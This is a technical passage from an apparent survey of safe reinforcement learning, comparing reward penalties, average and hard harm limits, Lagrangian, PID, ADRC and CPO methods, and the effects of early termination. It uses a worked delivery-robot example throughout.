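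Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove a lemma about a wider family of goals that includes constrained MDPs. For some of these goals, no *stationary* reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action, has exactly the right set of optimal policies. The reason is again that every stationary reward has a deterministic optimum and some goals, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible, don't. The title refers to the paper's positive result, that an ordinary learner can solve these problems if a second algorithm keeps changing the reward in response to what the agent has done so far. The solution is then the average of all the policies the learner produces, not the last one.

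Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a goal must be like for a single reward to suffice. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where each prize is a complete history of what the agent observed and did. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action, with a discount that may vary from step to step, captures the preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

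- *Completeness*: any two lotteries can be compared.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change that.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same event in front of two histories scales the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that event.

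An average harm limit breaks independence, as the delivery robot shows. Under a limit of 0.1, always taking the long route is better than always taking the short one, which is over the limit. Now mix each with the long route, half and half. The first mixture is still the long route every time, and earns 6. The second meets the limit exactly and earns 8, so the preference has reversed. Continuity fails too. The half-and-half policy is better than the long route, which is better than the forbidden short route. But mixing any amount of the short route into the half-and-half policy puts it over the limit and makes it worse than the long route, so there is no break-even point. (The paper's own example for continuity contains a slip, since it treats as forbidden a history that satisfies its constraint, but the claim is correct.)

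This result can be used to argue against either average limits or the independence axiom. Someone who finds independence compelling will find it odd that adding safe trips makes the short route acceptable, and will blame average limits. But if your job is to keep a city's yearly accident count under a ceiling, you want safe trips to offset risky ones, so you would reject the axiom instead.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) use a stricter test, under which a reward expresses a goal only if it ranks all policies in the right order. They reason that training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. By this test, no reward is equivalent to maximising one signal subject to a threshold on another, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy meets the threshold. If a reward only has to make one chosen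 policy optimal, one exists for any deterministic policy, so a designer who already knew that the robot should always take the long route could easily write one.

A designer can also give safety absolute priority without setting a limit. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity assumption for one outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs every other consideration. The agent then compares policies first on the probability of avoiding that outcome and uses reward only to break ties. They show that optimal policies in this setting keep many convenient properties of ordinary MDPs that constrained MDPs lose. The robot would always take the long route, and it would accept any detour to cut the risk by even one in a billion, so the scheme suits only harm that no amount of reward could justify.

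### The dispute over practice

These results concern perfectly optimised policies. What engineers should do depends more on what they know and what their tools can do.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They support this partly with a mathematical example, in which they minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x no larger than some level. For a level of 0.6, the answer is x ≈ 0.64, where the cosine is 0.8. But minimising cos x + w sin x always gives one of the two ends of the range, whatever the weight w, so the correct answer is never even tied for the minimum. In reinforcement learning, when policies can randomise, the constrained optimum does at least tie at some weight, because mixtures of policies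 fill in the trade-off curve. A designer who has to ship a single classifier can't use mixtures in that way.

They also object that finding a weight takes too much computation. In one experiment, half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and searching for an adequate penalty weight took seven full training runs, where a constrained method can do it in one. In another, a classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for adjusting a Lagrange multiplier, and 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy in those runs was 84%, against 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target.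 They admit that a finer search might well have found a good weight, so the experiment shows that the multiplier method is easier to tune, not that penalties cannot work. Both experiments trained classifiers, so neither tests how an agent explores.

Their last argument is that constraints improve accountability. People can check whether an agent meets a stated limit, and relaxing the limit visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. A language model that must never give unsafe answers could end up giving a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, even though nobody wrote down that this was acceptable.

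Ramirez and colleagues list objections to their own position. A penalty may describe the problem better when the designer wants less of something but has no threshold in mind, and in that case they agree and recommend a penalty. Penalties are also convenient because they fit existing training code, and they are often an adequate baseline after modest tuning. Constrained solvers can oscillate or diverge, and the usual fixes add settings to tune. A model that meets its limit on training data may also break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a penalty has this last problem too, and that unstable solvers are a reason to build better ones, though the second reply is less help to an engineer who needs a working robot this year.

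Nangue Tasse and colleagues, whose method sets the penalty from the agent's own value estimates, take the opposite view. Citing the reward hypothesis, they argue that designers should simply aim for a better reward. They add that a harm signal can be as hard to specify as a reward, and that constrained methods still violate their limits too often in practice, partly because researchers set the limits high.

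The two camps disagree less than it seems, because they have different goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues want the lowest achievable probability of harm and consider only deterministic policies. For the delivery robot, that amounts to a harm limit of zero, and any weight above 20 then gives exactly the constrained solution. Fixed weights become a problem when the designer permits some harm, but less than the agent would do without a limit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' complaint about specification is weaker, because the designer still has to tell their algorithm which states are unsafe. Their algorithm does save the designer from having to choose a weight or a limit.

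### When a limit is easier to state than a price

A limit is stated in units of the harm itself, so 0.1 bumps per trip means the same thing whatever the customer pays, whereas the switching point changes with the payments. Physics or a regulator already sets some limits. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. With that limit, nobody needs to decide how many minutes of travel time a kilowatt-hour is worth. Paternain and colleagues also judge that specifying the constrained problem is often considerably simpler than picking weights, because a weight has no straightforward relation to the behaviour it produces.

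A penalty is easier to use when harm has a market value and no natural ceiling, as with tyre wear or the electricity bill. It also gives the robot a reason to reduce harm at every level, whereas a limit gives it no reason to reduce harm that is already below the limit. Under a limit of 0.3 bumps per trip, the robot takes the short route every time and causes 0.2. If it could halve those bumps by giving up 0.01 of reward per trip, it would not do so, but a robot with a penalty weight of 5 would. A limit can also be impossible to meet. If an icy pavement raised the risk on every route above a limit of 0.1, the constrained problem would have no solution, but a penalised robot would still choose the best available route. When no solution exists, the multiplier in the Lagrangian method never stops growing, which Ramirez and colleagues suggest using as a warning sign.

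### What an average limit permits

The electric car needs a hard constraint, because even if it stays within its battery capacity on average, it will run out of charge on a trip that needs 110% of that capacity. In Wachi and colleagues' version, the total harm in an episode must stay at or below the threshold with probability 1.

A hard constraint of 0.1 bumps per trip rules out the short route for the delivery robot, since a single bump would violate it. The robot then earns 6 instead of 8. A hard constraint of one bump per trip lets the robot take the short route every time, with an average harm of 0.2. So a hard constraint is stricter than an average limit with the same threshold, but not necessarily stricter than one with a different threshold.

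*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference with an agent that can repeatedly take a damaging action, gaining one unit of reward and one of damage each time, until it chooses to stop. Under a hard constraint of 5 units, the best policy takes the action exactly five times. Under an average limit of 5, the policy in the comparison takes it with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the second does no damage in a sixth of its episodes, more than 5 units in about a third, and 10 or more in about 16%. Taking the action exactly five times would also satisfy the average limit, but the limit gives the agent no reason to prefer that steadier policy, which requires keeping count of the damage so far.

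A limit on the probability that an episode contains any harm falls between the two. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) require the agent to remain in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, and stress that this is not equivalent to limiting expected total harm. If every harmful event counts for at least 1, keeping average harm per episode at or below δ also keeps the probability of harm at or below δ. But keeping the probability at or below δ does not do the same for the average. A robot that does 10 units of harm in one episode out of 20 meets a 5% probability limit, yet its average harm is 0.5 per episode. Mestres and colleagues extended a constrained training method to cover such limits and ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, though the practical version of the method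 does not meet every assumption behind their guarantees.

A hard constraint, unlike the average limit of 0.1, can be written exactly as a penalty, and *Saute RL* does this with an infinite penalty. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the harm budget has an infinitely bad expected score, so a policy with a finite score must stay within the budget with probability 1. Real training has to use a large finite penalty, which *Saute RL* describes as a good approximation in many practical settings but not all.

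## How do Lagrangian methods enforce a limit, and do they hold it?

A designer who sets an average harm limit rarely knows which Lagrange multiplier goes with it. A Lagrangian method searches for the multiplier while the agent trains. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. From these, the algorithm estimates the policy's average harm per episode, J_c, and trains two value functions, one for future reward and one for future harm.
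2. The algorithm improves the policy as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but scores each step as r − λc.
3. The algorithm updates the multiplier by λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where d is the harm limit and η is a step size chosen by the designer.

The maximum keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for doing harm. *SGPC* (2026) lists several algorithms that combine this method with an ordinary one. For example, PPO-Lag adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each policy update small.

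SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of a software library's documentation, gives example code with a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035, so training begins with almost no penalty for harm. The code also divides the combined score by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier, so policy updates don't keep growing as λ grows. At λ = 24, for example, reward has a weight of 1/25 and harm 24/25. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another library, warns that results are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are small, it may break the limit.

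### A run on the two routes

Suppose the delivery robot has a harm limit of 0.1 units per delivery, the multiplier λ starts at 0, the step size is 60, and the robot finds the best policy for the current λ before each update. With λ = 0, it takes the short route and causes 0.2 units of harm per delivery. That is 0.1 over the limit, so λ rises by 60 × 0.1 = 6.

| Round | λ | Route | Average harm | Average reward |
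|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | short | 0.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | short | 0.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | short | 0.2 | 10 |
| 4 | 18 | short | 0.2 | 10 |
| 5 | 24 | long | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | short | 0.2 | 10 |
| 7 | 24 | long | 0 | 6 |

At 24, the multiplier λ is above the switching point of 20, so the robot changes to the long route. Its harm is now 0.1 under the limit, which brings λ back down to 18, and the robot alternates between the two routes from then on. Over each pair of rounds, it averages 0.1 units of harm and a reward of 8, the best possible result under this limit. But no single policy in the run achieves this, because one does twice the permitted harm and the other stays within the limit but earns only 6. A designer who stops training gets whichever policy is current. To average a reward of 8, they would have to keep both policies and pick one at random for each delivery.

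The excess harm from the first four rounds also keeps the average above the limit in later rounds. Every update adds η times the excess harm to λ, so after N rounds the average excess is λ/(ηN), provided that λ started at zero and the maximum never took effect. After 10 rounds, λ is 24 and the average harm is 0.14. After 100 rounds, the average harm is 0.104.

A smaller step size doesn't stop the alternation. With η = 6, the multiplier eventually moves between 19.8 and 20.4, and the robot still changes route every round. It also takes the short route for 34 rounds before its first change, instead of four.

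Yet the theory favours slow multipliers. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a typical condition for convergence: the value functions must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, with each slower step size shrinking towards zero relative to the next faster one. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) likewise assumes separate time-scales. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) that, with a slow multiplier, the agent may go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

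### Oscillation as a control problem

Training changes a neural network gradually, which turns the alternation between routes into a slower swing. Suppose training raises q, the probability of taking the short route, while λ is below 20 and lowers it while λ is above 20. When λ passes 20, q is still high, so harm is still over the limit and λ keeps rising. λ peaks only when q has fallen to 0.5 and harm is back at the limit, a quarter of a cycle after harm peaked. By then λ is well above 20, so training keeps lowering q.

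Stooke and colleagues saw this lag in their own training runs and recognised it from control engineering. Under the plain update, λ is η times the running total of all past excess harm. Engineers call that *integral control*, and a badly tuned integral controller swings in just this way. Whether the swings die out depends on a damping matrix, which Platt and Barr worked out in 1988 for constrained optimisation in general:

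A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

Here f is the quantity to minimise (reward with its sign reversed), g is the excess harm, and ∇² is the curvature of each with respect to the policy's parameters. If A is positive definite, which roughly means the combined surface curves upwards in every direction, the process settles on a solution that meets the constraint. For the delivery robot, reward and harm are both linear in q, so A is zero and nothing damps the swings.

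Stooke and colleagues add the two other terms of a standard industrial controller, known as PID for *proportional*, *integral* and *derivative*. In the notation used here, their rule is

λ = max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I I + K_D D)

where I is the running total of excess harm, kept at or above zero, and D is the latest increase in harm, or zero if harm fell. The three K's are settings. The proportional term responds to the current excess and vanishes when the excess does, so it doesn't carry old violations forward. Mathematically, it adds to the damping matrix a term that can never be negative. With that term, the delivery robot's q and λ spiral in towards 0.5 and 20, and the robot can hold the half-and-half policy that the plain rule only passes through. The derivative term raises λ while harm is still climbing, perhaps before it reaches the limit, though Stooke and colleagues caution that it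 may cause instability.

For example, in one Safety Gym task, a simulated four-legged robot presses buttons under a harm limit of 200. With the plain update, harm and the multiplier oscillated throughout training. PID control reduced these swings and kept the robot within the limit.

Later tests have been less favorable to PID. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, with a harm limit of 25. They first fixed the multiplier at many values and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. The value at which harm just met the limit differed from task to task, and reward dropped at higher values. The plain adjusted multiplier matched this best fixed value on two tasks and beat it on the other two, which involve pressing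 buttons and pushing a box. Adjusting the multiplier can therefore improve the results as well as save the designer a search. Spoor and colleagues attribute the improvement to the very different path that learning takes when the multiplier changes during training.

PID control could reduce the oscillations in the paper's experiments, but it needed careful tuning and was not consistently better in stability or performance. According to the paper, the oscillations may matter less when training takes place in a simulator, because the designer can save the policy at many points and deploy the best one. When training uses a physical robot, the violations during training happen in the real world.

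### A controller that estimates disturbances

PID control still reacts after harm has changed. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC), another engineering technique, which makes two changes.

First, ADRC changes the target. Early in training, harm is usually far above the limit, and a controller that tries to close the gap at once overshoots. ADRC follows a target that starts at the agent's current level of harm and falls smoothly to d. Second, ADRC adds an *observer*, a small calculation that runs alongside training and estimates the combined effect on harm of everything except the multiplier, such as policy changes and measurement noise. The update then offsets this estimate directly, without waiting for the error to build up. Both the plain update and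 PID control are special cases of the ADRC rule.

The authors tested the three rules with four base algorithms. On two Safety Gymnasium tasks, the percentage of training in which harm exceeded the limit was as follows:

| Base algorithm | Car pushes box: plain | PID | ADRC | Racing car drives to goals: plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
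| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC has the lowest rate in every row, but the agents still broke the limit for 29% to 71% of training. On the driving task, the improvement is also small for DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored experience. In the run used for comparison on that task, removing the sliding target from the PPO agent raised violations from 33% to 65%, and removing the automatic setting of the observer raised them to 54%, so both parts contribute.

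Raising one of the controller's gains from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%, so the settings still need careful tuning, although the ADRC paper describes the method as robust to them because every value tested beat the alternatives. Policies did better after training than during it. On a swimming task with a speed limit, ADRC agents broke the limit 12% to 14% of the time, and PID agents 28% to 38%.

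### Should every state have its own multiplier?

A single multiplier penalizes a unit of harm equally in a crowded passage and an empty corridor. That suits a limit on average harm, which is a single constraint. Some designers instead want a hard constraint, with no violations from any starting state. This amounts to a separate constraint for each state, each with its own multiplier. Since a robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, a neural network has to compute the multiplier from the state.

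*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that under such a rule a single multiplier tends to make the agent too cautious in safe places and leave it unsafe in dangerous ones. A network can give each state its own multiplier, large in the passage and close to zero in the corridor. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* describes these learned multipliers as a slowly changing record of which states the policy can keep safe. If the policy can no longer stay safe from some state, the multiplier there increases.

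However, networks oscillate even more than single multipliers. A network generalises, so raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it in nearby safe states. Once the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, the network may also forget the multiplier that kept the policy away, as the deep Q-networks in the last example of rare catastrophes forgot their accidents.

Yang and colleagues use two remedies. The first is a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately, while the multiplier is still adjusting. Stooke and colleagues had noted that such a penalty damps oscillation similarly to their proportional term. The second remedy changes how the network learns. For each state x, Yang and colleagues calculate a target for the multiplier's next value, max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)), and train the network to reproduce it. F(x) measures the violations that lie ahead from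 x, and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. They prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and report higher returns and better safety than existing methods.

A multiplier that depends on both state and action isn't always necessary in practice. *EigenSafe* (2025) requires one in theory, but its implementation used a single number, which grew large enough during training to enforce the constraint.

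### Constrained policy optimisation

The main alternative to a Lagrangian method is *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. It doesn't carry a slowly changing multiplier from one round to the next. At each round it considers only policies close to the current one and picks the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted harm is within the limit. The prediction for harm is

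J_c(new) ≈ J_c(old) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ)

A_c, the harm *advantage*, measures how much more future harm an action leads to than the old policy's usual behaviour. The average covers the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new one would take there. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a *recovery step*, the step that reduces predicted harm the most.

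For the delivery robot, the harm prediction is exact, and nothing causes CPO to alternate. Starting from q = 0.2, it raises q in small steps until harm reaches the limit at q = 0.5, and stops there. Starting from q = 0.9, it first takes recovery steps to get back within the limit.

In larger tasks the prediction is only approximate, so CPO guarantees only that each policy nearly satisfies the limit. CPO is also slower and harder to implement than a Lagrangian method, because it uses second derivatives and tests several step lengths in each round. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in the original Safety Gym study (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019). Achiam, the lead author of CPO, co-wrote both the Safety Gym study and the paper by Stooke and colleagues.

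### What happens when the limit is zero

Most published experiments permit some harm, often 25 units per episode. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that permitting any harm makes no sense when any harm would be a catastrophe. They tested ten existing constrained methods with the limit set to zero. Limiting average harm to zero is equivalent to a hard constraint of zero, because the harm signal is never negative and so a single harmful episode would raise the average above zero.

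When the limit is zero, the Lagrange multiplier λ can rise but never fall, because J_c − 0 can't be negative. This causes no problem in the two-route example, where λ goes from 0 to 12 to 24 and stays there, with the robot on the long route. But if the long route also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bump, λ would keep rising slowly for as long as training continued. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, with small values permitting harm and large ones causing lasting overcaution.

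CPO has a different problem. Suppose the best policy is to enter a room and then press the safe one of two buttons. An untrained agent sometimes enters and sometimes presses the wrong button. While any chance of a wrong press remains, CPO is in its recovery phase, and the quickest way to reduce harm includes entering the room less often. Wagner and colleagues prove for a small example of this kind that the agent never becomes more likely to enter than it was at the start, so an agent that begins by entering 10% of the time can never earn more than 10% of the available reward.

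Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the greatest possible harm reduction (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. They trained all the methods for 20 million steps on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds. The table shows results for two of the tasks. In one, a car drives to goals among many hazards, and in the other, a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit.

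| Method, with a limit of zero | Car: reward | Car: harm per episode | Car: harmless episodes | Hopper: reward | Hopper: harm per episode | Hopper: harmless episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 2.6 | 54 | 45% | 890 | 2.9 | 58% |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.29 | 16 | 75% | 160 | 2.1 | 60% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | −0.79 | 23 | 69% | 1,000 | 0.08 | 84% |
| CPO | −0.89 | 13 | 82% | 880 | 0 | 100% |
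| SB-TRPO | 2.1 | 18 | 66% | 860 | 0.0003 | 100% |

On the hopping task, CPO held the limit exactly and lost little reward. On the driving task, none of the five methods came near zero harm. PPO-Lag earned the most reward but did harm in more than half its episodes. CPO was the safest, but its reward was negative, so its car did worse at the task than one that never moved. SB-TRPO struck a better balance between reward and safety, though a third of its episodes still included harm.

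Wagner and colleagues also ran the existing methods with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the agents used the allowance and became much less safe for little extra reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly. An average limit looser than the designer wants can therefore reduce safety while adding little reward. Even methods built to stay within the limit failed on the harder tasks, so Wagner and colleagues suspect causes that all the methods share, such as infrequent harm signals and noisy estimates from limited data. They recommend adding separate safeguards when the policy is in use.

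### A Lagrangian agent against a run-time override

One such safeguard checks each action before the machine carries it out. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda et al., 2026) compares it with a Lagrange multiplier on simulated balancing tasks, including a drone that hovers in a vertical plane. The agent decides how to steer and how long to wait before its next command. Long waits earn reward because they save communication, but they let the drone tilt further. In one version, a *run-time override* predicts the tilt at the next decision, and a conventional controller takes over if that tilt would exceed about 9.6 degrees. In the other, the agent's action goes ahead even if the predicted tilt exceeds the limit, but the agent then loses λ units of reward, with λ adjusted to keep such events to an average of 1%. The underlying reward also includes a penalty of 1,000 for tilting far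 enough to end the episode, so the Lagrangian agent had a fixed penalty and early termination as well.

Both versions used deep Q-networks, with three random seeds and 100 test episodes for each. The Lagrangian agent spent 35.4% of time steps beyond the tilt threshold at its best checkpoint and 59.4% by the end of training. The override version spent none beyond it, and its waits were about 50% longer.

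"Best" here means the checkpoint with the highest average reward per step, not the safest one. This probably makes the Lagrangian agent look worse, but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation. An average limit permits occasional violations, but the agent exceeded its average limit of 1% about 35-fold, so the multiplier had failed to enforce even the average.

Results on the other tasks suggest that this was not inevitable. On a pole-balancing cart, the Lagrangian agent's best checkpoint had no violations, though it waited half as long as the agent with the override. On a more complex drone that moves in three dimensions, the Lagrangian agent had no violations and waited as long as the agent with the override. That experiment used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. Haroon and colleagues believe this kept the drone away from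 the threshold. They report only one step size for the multiplier in the comparisons with deep Q-networks, so better tuning might have helped there too.

Haroon and colleagues present the override's zero violations as a consequence of its design, but they note in an appendix that their mathematical guarantee covers a combined measure of how far the drone is from steady hovering, and does not directly imply that the tilt stays under the threshold. An override also needs a model good enough to predict the next state and a backup controller that can rescue the machine, which engineers have for a hovering drone but not for a delivery robot in a crowd.

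### Eleven limits on walking robots

Limits have worked better where a small amount of violation is tolerable. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) used them to reduce the work of designing rewards for legged robots. Earlier controllers of this kind had between 6 and 14 reward terms, and engineers could spend months balancing them. Kim and colleagues kept three, which reward following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned the rest into 11 constraints. Six limit how often something undesirable happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the body touching the ground, and most of these are set at 2.5%. The other five limit averages, such as the speed at which feet slide on the ground.

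In place of a multiplier, the method has a *logarithmic barrier*. It maximises

J(π) + Σ log(d_k − J_k(π))/t

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_k is its harm under constraint k, d_k is that constraint's limit, and t sets how close to the limit the policy can profitably go. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as harm approaches the limit and hardly changes when harm is far below it. For the delivery robot with t = 10, the best policy takes the short route 47.5% of the time, causing 0.095 units of harm and earning 7.9. With t = 100, it earns 7.99. The barrier thus gives up a little reward in exchange for a single best policy, with no tie between the routes.

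A barrier works only when the robot's harm is already below the limit, and an untrained robot starts above it. Kim and colleagues therefore temporarily raise each limit to just above the robot's current level of harm and tighten it as the robot improves, similar to ADRC's sliding target.

All seven simulated robots met every limit after training. Six had four legs and one had two, and they weighed from 11 to 135 kg. Only the torque coefficient in the reward needed adjusting between robots. Several constraint settings also changed, such as how high the feet should lift, but these are in physical units such as metres, so an engineer can work them out from the robot's size. The choice of t could still determine whether a limit held. At t = 1,000, ten times the usual setting, unwanted body movement averaged 0.45, above its limit of 0.35.

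Kim and colleagues then put the controllers on two real four-legged robots without further training. Over about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, they checked the three constraints that one robot's sensors could measure directly. Joint angles were out of range 0.7% of the time, joint speeds 0.1% and joint torques 0.2%, all within the 2.5% allowed.

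## What does an agent learn when harm ends the episode?

With a penalty or a harm limit, the designer has to choose a number. Early termination penalizes harm indirectly, because the agent loses the reward it could still have earned. That loss depends on how much of the episode remains and how well the agent would have done in it, so the designer may not know how large it is.

The delivery robot can illustrate the calculation, with two changes. An episode is now a shift of several trips, and a bump ends the shift before the robot arrives, so it earns nothing for that trip. Let V be the reward the robot can expect from the trips after the current one. The short route is worth 0.8 × (10 + V), and the long route 6 + V.

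| Trips left | V | Short route | Long route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 | short |
| 2 | 8 | 14.4 | 14 | short |
| 3 | 14.4 | 19.5 | 20.4 | long |
| 4 | 20.4 | 24.3 | 26.4 | long |

The routes are equally good when the robot has V = 10 left to lose. With one or two trips left, it has less than that to lose and takes the short route, but with three or more it takes the long one. On a ten-trip shift, it takes the long route for eight trips and the short route after that, so 36% of its shifts still end in a bump. A bump on the last trip does as much harm as one on the first, but the robot loses only that trip's reward.

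A terminal penalty p, subtracted when the bump ends the shift, closes this gap. The robot then prefers the long route whenever V + p is above 10. On a single trip V is zero, so the penalty has to exceed 10, which is also enough on all the other trips.

Discounting shrinks V, so the robot loses less by causing harm. If nothing but a bump could end the shift, and the robot discounted each later trip by a factor γ, it would take the long route only if γ were above 0.625. An untrained agent that expects little reward also has little to lose, and the loss grows as the agent improves. The severity of the harm makes no difference, so the robot loses as much by brushing someone's sleeve as by breaking their leg.

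### When ending the episode pays

If an agent loses reward at every step, ending the episode when harm occurs can encourage harm. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per minute until it finishes its shift, and each careful trip takes 8 minutes. Ten careful trips score −80, while driving into someone at the depot gate after one minute ends the episode at −1. The careful shift scores higher only if the terminal penalty is above 79, and a longer shift needs a larger penalty. In the chain-walk, too, the unsafe exit scored higher (−1) than the goal (−2).

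The usual learning update gives a value of zero to everything after an episode ends, which is worse than a future of positive rewards and better than a future of negative ones. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy when all episodes have the same length, but it can reverse it when harm ends the episode.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, trained agents to keep a simulated double pendulum upright, using rewards shifted to be either always positive or always negative, with 12 agents in each condition. With a learner based on soft actor-critic, the average score in one simulator was about 8,660 with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones. The agents given negative rewards learned correctly, because letting the pendulum fall at once ends the episode and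 is a good way to stop losing points.

Kobayashi's remedy sets the value after termination lower than the agent's own estimate of it, so that ending the episode never looks better than continuing. With negative rewards, this raised the score from 36 to about 8,130. On an arm-reaching task in the same simulator, also with negative rewards, the remedy did slightly worse than the ordinary rule.

The sign of the reward is easiest to overlook when the agent learns its reward from data. In *generative adversarial imitation learning*, a second network, the discriminator, scores how closely the agent's actions resemble an expert's, and that score determines the agent's reward. One common formula makes this reward always positive, and another makes it always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes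 the two resulting faults. With *survival bias*, the agent avoids finishing the task so that it can keep collecting positive rewards. With *termination bias*, it ends the episode by whatever means is quickest.

They use a simple calculation to show how easily survival bias arises. Suppose the agent earns R for every action the expert would have taken and nothing for any other. It can copy the expert up to the last step and then alternate wrong and right actions forever. This scores at least as well as finishing when the discount factor γ satisfies γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for γ above about 0.618. Most practical agents use a γ close to 1.

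Jena and colleagues then trained agents in small grid worlds. In one, both the goal and a strip of lava ended the episode. Over three training runs with 20 test episodes each, success rates were as follows:

| Reward from the discriminator | Reached the goal in the lava room |
|---|---|
| Always positive | 0% |
| Constant negative, with no information about the expert | 65% |
| Always negative | 85% |
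| Positive or negative | 97% |

The constant negative reward contains no information about the task, but the agent trained on it still reached the goal about two times in three, because reaching the goal was one way to end the episode. In a room with four doors, where opening any door ended the episode but only the red one counted as success, this agent headed for the nearest door.

A test can hide such a bias when the bias suits the task. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) therefore includes two small diagnostic tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. One task gives a reward of +1 per step, so the agent should never leave, and the other gives −1, so it should leave immediately. Two implementations of adversarial imitation learning matched the expert on the first task and did worse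 than random behaviour on the second. A third implementation of the same algorithm succeeded on the second task and failed on the first. An agent that has only learned to prolong episodes could likewise look safe in a test where harm ends the episode.

### The early-terminated MDP

The robot on its last trip shows that termination alone may not enforce a limit. Sun and colleagues worked out when it does. They start from a constrained MDP with a harm limit d and build an ordinary MDP, the *early-terminated MDP*, that any standard algorithm can solve:

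1. The state includes b, the total harm so far in the episode.
2. While b is at or below d, the environment and the rewards are the same as before.
3. When b exceeds d, the agent moves to an end state, receives a final reward r_e, and earns nothing more.

If r_e is low enough, the best policy in the new problem is provably also the best policy in the original one. A policy that stays within the limit scores the same in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit keeps its reward up to that point and then receives r_e, so a low enough r_e brings its score below that of the best permitted policy.

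The guarantee therefore depends on both termination and a terminal penalty. It also assumes a deterministic environment, in which a fixed sequence of actions always does the same amount of harm. If outcomes are random, the construction enforces a hard constraint, which can be stricter than the designer's original limit on average harm.

Termination also saves the agent from learning about situations it should never be in. Sun and colleagues measure the saving with *regret*, the total reward an agent misses during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. They consider a deterministic environment with |S| states, of which |S_c| are harmful and impossible to leave. The worst-case regret without termination, divided by the worst-case regret with it, is at least

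|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

If 60 of 100 states are harmful, the ratio is 100/41, or about 2.4. If only five are, it is about 1.04, so termination saves little when few states are harmful.

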